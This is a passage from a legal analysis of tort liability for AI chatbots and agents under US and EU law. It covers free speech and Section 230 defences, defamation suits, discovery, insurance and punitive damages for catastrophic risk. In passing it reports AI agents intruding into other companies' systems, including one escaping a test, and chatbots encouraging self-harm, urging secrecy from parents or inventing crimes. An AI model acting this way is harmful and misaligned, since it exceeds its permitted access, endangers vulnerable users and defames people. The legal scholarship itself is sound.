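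For now, careless supervision is the best claim for a victim like Hugging Face, and public nuisance is the best claim for a state that wants the testing to change. California's courts can decide fairly soon whether the nuisance claim is valid if OpenAI challenges it on a demurrer and the losing side appeals. Resolving the careless supervision claim would take a suit by a company whose systems an AI agent entered, and an appellate ruling on whether negligence law covers the cost of cleaning up an intrusion.

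## Free speech and platform immunity as defences

AI companies have two defences that could end many of these suits before a court considers whether the company was careless or its product defective. The first is that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, protects what a chatbot tells its users. The amendment applies to private suits too, because a court uses government power when it awards damages for speech. The second is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. No appellate court appears to have decided how either defence applies to text written by a model. The authority consists mainly of a few trial court rulings, most of them on motions to dismiss.

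### The case for protecting chatbot output

Character Technologies raised the free speech defence in *Garcia*, the suit over a 14-year-old's suicide. It compared its chatbots to the characters that players meet in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). It also argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims blaming media companies for a suicide or killing, and that its users have a right to receive what the chatbots write.

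The argument from users' rights avoids the question of whether software can be a speaker. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver any communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign senders.

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, bases his argument on users' rights in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). He starts from a 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are speech because they communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, even though players help determine the plot. Calvert thinks the same reasoning covers a chatbot that plays a character and answers its user.

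The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, compares OpenAI's Model Spec, which tells ChatGPT to avoid gore and to answer factual questions from reliable sources, to social media companies' rules about which posts to remove. The Supreme Court treated such rules as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). EFF, a digital rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no free speech protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it, which is a strong reason for courts not to hold that output is never speech.

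The argument that a model's outputs reflect its developer's editorial choices is weakest for the outputs that lead to lawsuits. OpenAI told its model not to encourage self-harm. If ChatGPT encouraged it anyway, OpenAI can hardly describe that output as its own editorial choice.

### What the *Garcia* court decided

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and the heading of that part of her order added "at this stage". She did let the company assert its users' rights. Her complaint was that the defendants had listed other media that courts protect without explaining how a chatbot resembles them. Nor had they explained, in her view, why "words strung together by an LLM" count as speech, as Courthouse News reported. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind that runs a chatbot.)

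The order stopped short of deciding that the First Amendment does not apply or that the outputs are not protected speech, although Tech Justice Law, which worked on Garcia's side, describes it that way. The free speech group FIRE wanted an appeals court to step in quickly, and warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about a new medium can become defaults for decades. Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and the settlement then left the question open.

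Calvert objects that Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody*, which was about editors' rights, while *Garcia* concerned readers' rights. Barrett had doubted whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove. Calvert's criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the opposing brief, in which TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose. A right to receive speech applies only if there is speech to receive, and a chatbot's reply, unlike the propaganda written abroad in the 1965 case, has no human author.

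Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most tort claims will fail unless the plaintiff can prove incitement. Incitement is speech intended to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so, and an AI company will almost never have intended such action.

This probably overstates the protection, because courts have sometimes held people responsible for words without applying the incitement test. California's supreme court rejected a free speech defence in *Weirum*, the radio contest case. Massachusetts's highest court did the same in 2019, when it upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressured her boyfriend to kill himself, mostly by text message and phone. But a California appeals court ruled in 1988 that the First Amendment protected the singer Ozzy Osbourne from a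 suit over a listener's suicide. A chatbot that answers one distressed person, message by message, seems closer to the young woman than to Osbourne, whose song was addressed to the public at large.

The free speech defence is stronger when the chatbot only supplied facts. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment in the suit over the Florida State University shooting, and the victim's widow replied in October that the amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The wording of the conversations could be decisive. Many people have good reasons to ask when a campus is busy, so answering that question is easier to defend than giving advice on finding the most victims.

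### Design, ideas and advertising

Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas in it. A similar distinction matters under the First Amendment, because courts are far more suspicious of a rule that penalises a message than of one that applies regardless of the message.

One way to judge how open a claim is to a free speech defence is to ask whether the jury would have to find that an idea was harmful. It would have to if the complaint is that a chatbot discussed a pessimistic philosopher with an adult, but not if the complaint is that an app let a child talk to a chatbot all night without checking the child's age. A claim that a chatbot told a suicidal boy to hide his plans from his parents is harder to classify because it depends on the chatbot's words, but the harm comes from pressure on one person, and the jury does not have to judge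 anyone's opinion.

The strength of a free speech defence also depends on the remedy. If a court awards damages for a missing age check, adults can still read whatever the chatbot writes. An order barring chatbots from discussing suicide would also stop novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives from discussing it with them, and users' right to receive speech would then be a serious objection.

Since 1980 the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects commercial speech only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. A company that advertises a false accuracy rate therefore has almost no free speech defence.

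Some laws requiring accuracy apply beyond advertising. The ACLU says the FTC enforced the Fair Credit Reporting Act against RealPage, whose automated screening wrongly linked some prospective tenants to criminal records, and announced a similar settlement with RentGrow in July 2026. Courts have repeatedly upheld the Act, even though the reports it covers are a form of speech.

### Why Section 230 fits poorly

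Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prohibits treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, only that person is liable. If Meta helped to write the libel, it is also a provider and loses the protection.

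A chatbot's developer seems at least partly responsible for sentences that its model composed. The developer could say that the model only remixes what other people wrote, but Daily Journal argues that this defence should fail if the false statement didn't exist until the chatbot produced it. The defence is stronger when a search summary repeats a newspaper's mistake.

The closest ruling is in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit by investors over advertisements that scammers had used to promote Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. The investors alleged that Meta's own generative AI tool had produced some of the text and images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, who also has one of the Soelberg cases, refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. The scammers had supplied the inspiration, but he wrote that the language was "still the creation of Meta", according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply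 to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog. On the same day he dismissed a companion suit that alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread such advertisements.

The investors had defeated one defence by arguing that their suit concerned Meta's own false statements about shares. In June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* as well, because that argument made it in substance a securities case, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law.

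Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think Seeborg was wrong about Section 230. They argue that a generative tool's output depends on the user's input, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. That argument is reasonable when a tool polishes a lie the user typed in, but it doesn't apply to a chatbot that invents a criminal conviction in response to an innocent question. Crowell & Moring contrast *Bouck* with a 2024 ruling that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. The two rulings are easy to reconcile, since removing a post adds nothing to what the user wrote.

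Section 230 has also become less useful to companies that can invoke it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so a company whose Section 230 defence is rejected early will probably have to defend the whole case before it can appeal. Techdirt harshly criticised the ruling, arguing that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases quickly. In April, Massachusetts's highest court had refused to apply Section 230 to claims that Instagram's design features injure children, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026).

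The two defences also conflict. A developer that calls a chatbot's answer its own protected expression cannot easily claim immunity on the ground that someone else provided the answer. It can avoid this contradiction by basing its free speech defence on users' rights instead of its own.

### Defamation

Defamation is the best test of both defences because the statement itself is the legal wrong, so the plaintiff does not need to present it as a design flaw. The tort already includes limits that protect free speech. Since 1964 public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A court can therefore accept that chatbot output is speech and still hold the company liable for it.

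*Walters v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI won, is the most complete decision so far. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it generated a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun rights foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia trial judge, Tracie Cason, granted OpenAI summary judgment on three separate grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out all three.

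Cason held first that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had seen repeated disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after ChatGPT's training data ended. He found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a chatbot it knew would invent facts. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error no matter how careful it had been, which is strict liability. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and he did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's precautions industry-leading. He also failed to prove actual malice and admitted that he had suffered no harm. Georgia law barred punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction (Loeb & Loeb (2025)).

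The ruling on disclaimers is narrow, since the only reader was a sceptical journalist who checked. An employer who looks up an applicant and reads about a fraud conviction may hire someone else without checking. The reasoning on fault is also open to question. Goldman's blog points out that the judge measured OpenAI against an industry standard that OpenAI largely sets, and under *The T.J. Hooper* a whole industry's practice can be careless.

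In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge refused to follow *Walters* before the parties had exchanged evidence. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over 22 statements by Google's AI products, many of which accused him of sexual assault or other crimes. He had already settled a suit against Meta, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). Google's motion argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone read the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered damage. Google did not contend that the statements were true, and its motion did not rely on Section 230, which the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, think offers no protection here.

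Judge Meghan Adams held that he had, under a Delaware rule that requires only that success be possible. She could not tell which disclaimers readers had seen, and Delaware does not require proof that any reader believed the statements.

Part of Starbuck's case relies on what the chatbot said about itself. It allegedly told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Adams would not rule out that it could examine its own programming. That is generous even for an early stage, because a chatbot that invents convictions can also invent a user count. Starbuck's complaints to Google are much better evidence. He says he wrote to its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements came later.

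Complaints matter because a person responsible for the publication must have the guilty state of mind, and until someone complains, nobody at the company is likely to know what its chatbot says about a particular individual. When the plaintiff is a public figure, defamation law may therefore work mainly as a duty on the company to respond to complaints. Courts will have to decide how specific a complaint must be. For example, a politician might report that a chatbot has falsely said they committed a murder, and a week later it might falsely say they committed a robbery. Staff would have known that the chatbot was making up crimes about the politician, but not that it had made up the robbery.

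In *Keene v. Google*, a case in federal court in Illinois, the former FBI operative James Keene alleges that Google's search summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says that Google privately apologised and that other false summaries followed. Google argued that its disclaimers mean users would not take the summaries as fact (Mealey's, *Google* (2026)). In September 2026 the judge let part of the case proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene filed an amended complaint in October (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026)).

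Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have the strongest facts of any plaintiff. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI search results that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued it. PPC Land reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts because of what they found on Google. A jury can count those losses, and if the court does not class Wolf River as a public figure, the company will probably have to prove only negligence. Google moved the case to federal court, and no ruling on the merits was publicly known by early December 2026.

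The German ruling against Google's search summaries shows how a court may treat disclaimers when neither American defence applies. The Munich judges found that the summary gave readers no sign that it was unreliable, and ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. Google said it would appeal, the journalist Connor reported.

### When an AI agent acts

Neither defence helps much when an AI agent does something other than communicate. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York from using a nuisance law to close an adult bookshop over prostitution on the premises. The Court reasoned that the law was aimed at conduct that had nothing to do with books. California's claim over the Hugging Face attack is similar because it concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not what the models expressed.

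Even the ACLU, which defends developers' editorial choices, accepts that governments may regulate AI systems that carry out cyberattacks, drive vehicles or decide whom to hire. On hiring, it cites a 1973 decision that let Pittsburgh stop a newspaper from sorting job advertisements by sex. By the same reasoning, a program that rejects applicants would not gain free-speech protection merely by delivering its decision as a written score.

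Section 230 covers only claims that treat a company as a publisher or speaker. Someone who sues over an unwanted purchase or a deleted database is not making that kind of claim.

Many of an AI agent's actions, however, are messages, such as emails, reviews or articles like the one attacking the programmer Scott Shambaugh. If the user dictates an accusation and the agent posts it unchanged, the agent's supplier has a good Section 230 defence because the words are the user's. If the agent composes the accusation, *Bouck* suggests that the supplier is partly responsible for it.

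Suppliers could respond that an AI agent's words are the user's, citing the Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling, which treated an agent as the user's tool. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, takes that case as a sign that courts still don't know who performs the legally significant act online. The suppliers' argument seems weak for words the user never saw. Under Section 230, the same content can have more than one provider, so the supplier would remain responsible for its part even if the user was responsible too.

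The Florida State case could produce the next ruling on whether a chatbot's answers are speech, and an appellate ruling in that case would carry much more weight than *Garcia*. An appellate court still needs to decide how Section 230 applies to a falsehood that a model invented, which may take longer if companies keep choosing not to raise the defence. *Starbuck* should show sooner what counts as actual malice, once Google has to disclose who read Starbuck's complaints and what they did next.

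## Proving the case and collecting the money

A victim whose claim survives the free speech and Section 230 defences still has to prove it and find someone who can pay. AI companies hold most of the evidence, and the worst harms that critics fear would bankrupt any company that caused them. The sources on these problems are a disclosure order in a copyright case, Supreme Court rulings on arbitration and class actions, insurers' filings and scholarship. No court has yet dealt with an AI developer that caused more harm than it could pay for.

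### The records a claimant needs

To prove that the travel firm's AI agent entered its computer system, the rival would start with its own server logs, which may show when the intrusion happened and where it came from. The travel firm has the customer's request and the settings it chose for the agent. The developer knows which version of the model was running and has the results of its safety tests and any warnings from its staff. To prove negligence, the rival would probably need records from both companies.

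*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs reveal too little about their testing for anyone to establish liability when harm occurs. It proposes standard safety documentation, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare. Yao would make detailed logging part of a developer's duty of care. Logs would help most with AI agents, whose harmful step may come hours after the last human instruction.

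A claimant who repeats a question to a chatbot in court may not get the same answer, so a saved copy of the original conversation is much stronger evidence than a demonstration. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and their answers depend on the earlier conversation, stored memories and the developer's current instructions. Developers also replace models often. Even with the right version, an expert would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts. Failure to reproduce an answer is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot never gave it.

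### What courts have ordered companies to disclose

In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. The best-known discovery order against an AI company came in a copyright suit by *The New York Times* and other news publishers. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had wanted to search for conversations involving the publishers and produce only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the court relied on three privacy safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the conversations they received.

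A similar order could help an injured person prove a pattern. If a chatbot mishandles one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples. But without names, nobody could find out what happened to those 200 users.

Injury claimants have so far sought much less, usually one person's conversations. Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to give Jane Doe's lawyers her alleged stalker's logs within days of her suit, and another judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. Timing may be a bigger obstacle than privacy. Federal judges often postpone discovery until they have ruled on a motion to dismiss, so a plaintiff has to describe what the company did wrong before seeing its records. (The European Union's new product liability rules let courts presume a defect if a company withholds relevant evidence.)

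### Linking the carelessness to the harm

Suppose a developer carelessly skips a round of safety tests, and its model then gives someone dangerous advice. The victim has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it or hold the model back. Gabriel Weil thinks this will often be too difficult with systems that nobody fully understands, which is one reason he favours strict liability.

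Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that courts already relax the rules on proving causation when those rules would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. It was hard to show that the excess had caused the disease, because a normal dose might also have caused it. A federal appeals court still upheld the finding of liability, because the reason an overdose is careless is that it makes such injuries more likely.

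Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would also let juries infer carelessness from certain behaviour, such as a model encouraging suicide, without more evidence of what the developer did wrong. This seems fair for behaviour that no competent developer would tolerate. It would help less when people disagree about whether the model behaved badly, as they might over a sympathetic but unwise answer.

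A harder problem is that some evidence is never created. A developer that tests for a danger and finds it has proof of its own knowledge, which can lead to punitive damages, so liability can discourage testing. Developers can also avoid keeping logs by publishing a model for anyone to download and run. If a criminal uses that model in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model it was, so liability can give developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Although the article defends negligence law, Ramakrishnan concedes that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' safety work beforehand. California's allegation that OpenAI disclosed only a fraction of its testing incidents suggests that the concern is practical.

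### Arbitration and class actions

Many consumer contracts require disputes to go to a private arbitrator and bar class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrides a state rule against such terms. The dispute was over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone AT&T had advertised as free. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included both provisions, with a short period for opting out. Arbitration usually allows less discovery than a court, and it is often confidential, so one customer's success may not help the next customer.

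These clauses generally bind only people who accepted them, so they do not bind the travel firm's rival or most victims of a violent user. Children can usually cancel their contracts, although one mother told a Senate hearing in 2025 that Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration and cited terms capping its liability at $100. The Supreme Court has held that a private arbitration agreement does not stop a federal agency from suing.

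Where the contract allows a class action, the plaintiffs must usually show that the questions they share outweigh the individual ones. This is easier when every user was overcharged in the same way than when private conversations affected each user differently. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company's software wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses to seek damages over the false alerts. A federal court would probably also bar a damages claim over a chatbot's false statement if only the user had seen it and it had harmed no one.

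Small losses are the least likely to be compensated. Suppose an AI shopping agent picks an overpriced product for 5 million customers, costing each of them $4. Together they lose $20 million, but hardly anyone will bring a case over $4. When a company's terms ban class actions, lawyers sometimes file thousands of arbitration claims at once, which can cost the company a lot in fees, but they first have to find enough willing customers. Otherwise the company keeps the money unless a regulator acts. Since the FTC can no longer easily recover consumers' money, that will often have to be a state attorney general.

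### Purely financial losses

Hugging Face would also run into courts' reluctance to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. Courts are reluctant partly because such losses spread so widely. If an AI agent disables a payment company for a day, shops lose sales, their suppliers lose orders and the suppliers' staff lose shifts. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable in negligence to a lender that had relied on their audit, because it feared liability without any clear limit. Courts also expect businesses to divide such risks by contract, but that doesn't help someone who has no contract with the AI company.

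This rule leaves a gap when an AI agent does something that would be fraud if a person did it. Fraud requires a guilty state of mind, which software lacks, and a negligence claim would fail because the victim lost only money. Ramakrishnan would fill the gap with a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He relies partly on a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court let a charity sue an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had defrauded the charity.

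This duty is usefully narrow. A broader duty, such as a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, might let users sue a developer for retiring a model they loved, as some users loved OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Ramakrishnan also considers an AI agent that repeatedly enters a database without damaging it but leaves the owner with a large bill for investigating. He thinks tort law currently offers no remedy. In 2003 California's supreme court rejected Intel's trespass claim over unwanted emails that had neither damaged nor slowed its computers.

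### What insurers will cover

Insurers pay many tort claims, so a policy exclusion can leave a victim with a judgment against a small business that has no money. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US market, published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second removes cover only for the last of these, and the third applies to injury or damage from products and finished work.

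By the end of July 2026, insurers' filings had produced 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions, 2,369 of them in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Under the broadest wording, a builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the same job. A filing lets an insurer use the wording but doesn't show how many customers' policies contain it, and the company that counted the filings also sells insurance. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies. Professional policies matter more to the travel firm, because general liability policies seldom cover a customer's purely financial loss.

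Many policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. New products are arriving slowly. Rosanes's August article found no replacement policy from an "admitted" insurer, one that a state has licensed to sell there. In October a start-up called Harbor raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). Monitoring could prevent some losses, but Harbor would need much larger insurers behind it to pay an award like the $243 million against Tesla.

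Insurers lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses, as EconoFact explains. They also depend on losses happening separately, as house fires mostly do, but a flaw in one popular AI model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day.

AI developers have the largest insurance shortfall. Carrier Management (2025) relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers broadly lacked the capacity to cover model developers. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 stock market filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list even remote risks in such filings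 to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, but this warning matches what the Aon executive said.

### Harm larger than the company

A defendant that cannot pay is "judgment-proof", and has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond its assets. A developer worth $10 billion whose system might cause $1 trillion in damage is in this position. In the magazine Noema, Weil gave the example of an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts the company that made it.

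Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if a disaster occurs. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. The first three columns below use his figures, and the other two follow from them.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
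|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest for the developer. Including the expected loss, it costs $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. The public would be much better off with the comprehensive programme, which prevents $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced one for an extra $150 million.

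Negligence law improves on this only if the court's standard is fairly low. A developer with the basic programme can save at most $50 million by satisfying the court. It would pay an extra $40 million for the advanced programme if that were certain to satisfy the court. But Learned Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme, which costs an extra $190 million, so a developer that cared only about money would keep the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Managers also care about their reputations and other people's lives, but the example suggests that neither form of liability is enough for the largest risks.

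*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide that Ramakrishnan co-wrote for RAND, explains to developers and policymakers how tort law applies when AI models cause large-scale harm or people use them to cause it. But victims of a catastrophe can collect no more from the developer than its assets and insurance will cover.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a new form of punitive damages that would make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a developer caused a smaller harm that it could pay for, and the same conduct also risked a catastrophe that nobody could pay for, the court would add a charge for that risk.

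Suppose training and releasing a model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $500 billion loss. The expected loss is $50 million. Suppose too that the same activity is expected to cause 0.1 smaller accidents that lead to a successful claim, or one for every ten such models. The punitive damages in each accident should then be:

$50 million ÷ 0.1 = $500 million

The developer has a one-in-ten chance of paying $500 million, so its expected payment is $50 million, which equals the risk it creates. It would therefore have a reason to spend up to $50 million to eliminate that risk, even though it could never pay $500 billion.

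The size of the award depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the award should be $5 billion, and if it were 1 in 100,000, it should be $50 million. Experts could disagree in good faith by more than that factor of 100. The number of smaller accidents matters just as much. If only one model in 1,000 caused such an accident before a catastrophe, each award would have to be $50 billion, which could itself bankrupt the developer.

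Developers might also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger risk. Weil accepts this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says the award should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's system would probably justify a large award, because better containment would reduce both risks. A chatbot's false statement about a radio host would justify little or nothing. This refinement is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate the correlation too.

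Current law is also a serious obstacle. In most tort cases, California allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, but Weil's charge would apply even to a careful developer. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $5 million in losses, that limit would hold the award to roughly $45 million, not $500 million. The Court added in 2007 that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil has an argument because the Court has let juries consider harm that was likely but didn't happen, though it is hard to call a 1-in-10,000 chance likely.

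*Insuring emerging risks* (2025) proposes combining wider punitive damages with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. Compulsory insurance guarantees victims some money, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover, and insurers are currently reducing their exposure.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 24 US specialists rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. They considered most of the measures uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They favoured voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and ranked mandatory audits and standards among the least promising options. The panel was small and answered in early 2025, before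 most of the suits and incidents that now dominate the debate. Still, its support for rewarding disclosure is a useful answer to Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages developers from looking for risks.

A completed trial over a chatbot death would show how many of a developer's internal records a plaintiff can obtain and whether those records are enough to prove causation. State supreme courts can decide whether negligence law covers third parties who lose only money because of an AI agent. Weil's proposal would probably need a state statute first, and then a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on whether a company can owe punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened.

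## What new statutes add

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software, and California has enacted two narrower laws about AI. In the US Congress, some bills would make AI companies easier to sue and others would override state AI laws. This section relies mostly on the text of statutes and bills, because courts have had little time to apply the new laws.

### Software as a product in Europe

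The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies first market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Each member state must pass its own laws to achieve what the directive requires.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, and software counts as a product. This settles for Europe whether software is a product, an issue on which American trial judges have disagreed. The rule applies whether the software runs on a phone or in the cloud, and whether or not the user pays for it. The company that provides an AI system is its manufacturer. If a deployer builds a product on a defective model, the victim can claim the full loss from either the deployer or the model's developer. Open-source software developed or supplied outside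 a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the content of an e-book or a media file. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. AI companies will probably compare a chatbot's answer to that column. The better view seems to be that the chatbot is software and that a measurable tendency to give dangerous advice is a defect in it, but the directive's text does not settle this.

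Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, including by children, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the recitals, which explain the directive and guide its interpretation, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. For injuries to people, this closes much of the attribution gap, because the victim has to show a defect but not that anyone chose or foresaw what the software did.

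### Learning and updates after sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software it still controls, from an update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that hosts a chatbot keeps that control, so it will rarely have this defence.

The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. For a hosted chatbot, that period continues after launch. The argument looks weak for well-known failures such as flattery or invented facts, and stronger for a kind of behaviour that no researcher had seen.

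The rule on changes may also determine which chatbots the new law covers. The directive applies only to products marketed after December 8, 2026, and ChatGPT has been on the market since 2022. However, a substantially modified product counts as new from the day of the modification, even if the change results from an AI system's continued learning. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. A new model would often meet that test, unlike a small correction. Some of the first lawsuits may therefore be about which update a victim was using.

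### Getting evidence and proving the case

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to make the company disclose the evidence it has. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. The company may have to compile its records into a form an outsider can understand.

Courts must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

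- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A missing activity log can count if the law required one.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during normal use.

If a claimant proves a defect and the harm is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. Another presumption is designed for cases like those about AI, where technical complexity can make proof excessively difficult. When it does, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

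On proof, the directive mostly gives Europeans what American plaintiffs already have. Suppose experts put the chance that a chatbot's design caused an injury at 65%. In a country whose courts normally require near certainty, the claim would fail under the ordinary rule but could succeed under the directive's presumption. An American plaintiff would already win on that evidence, because US civil courts require only that a fact be more likely than not. Americans have also long had a right to discovery.

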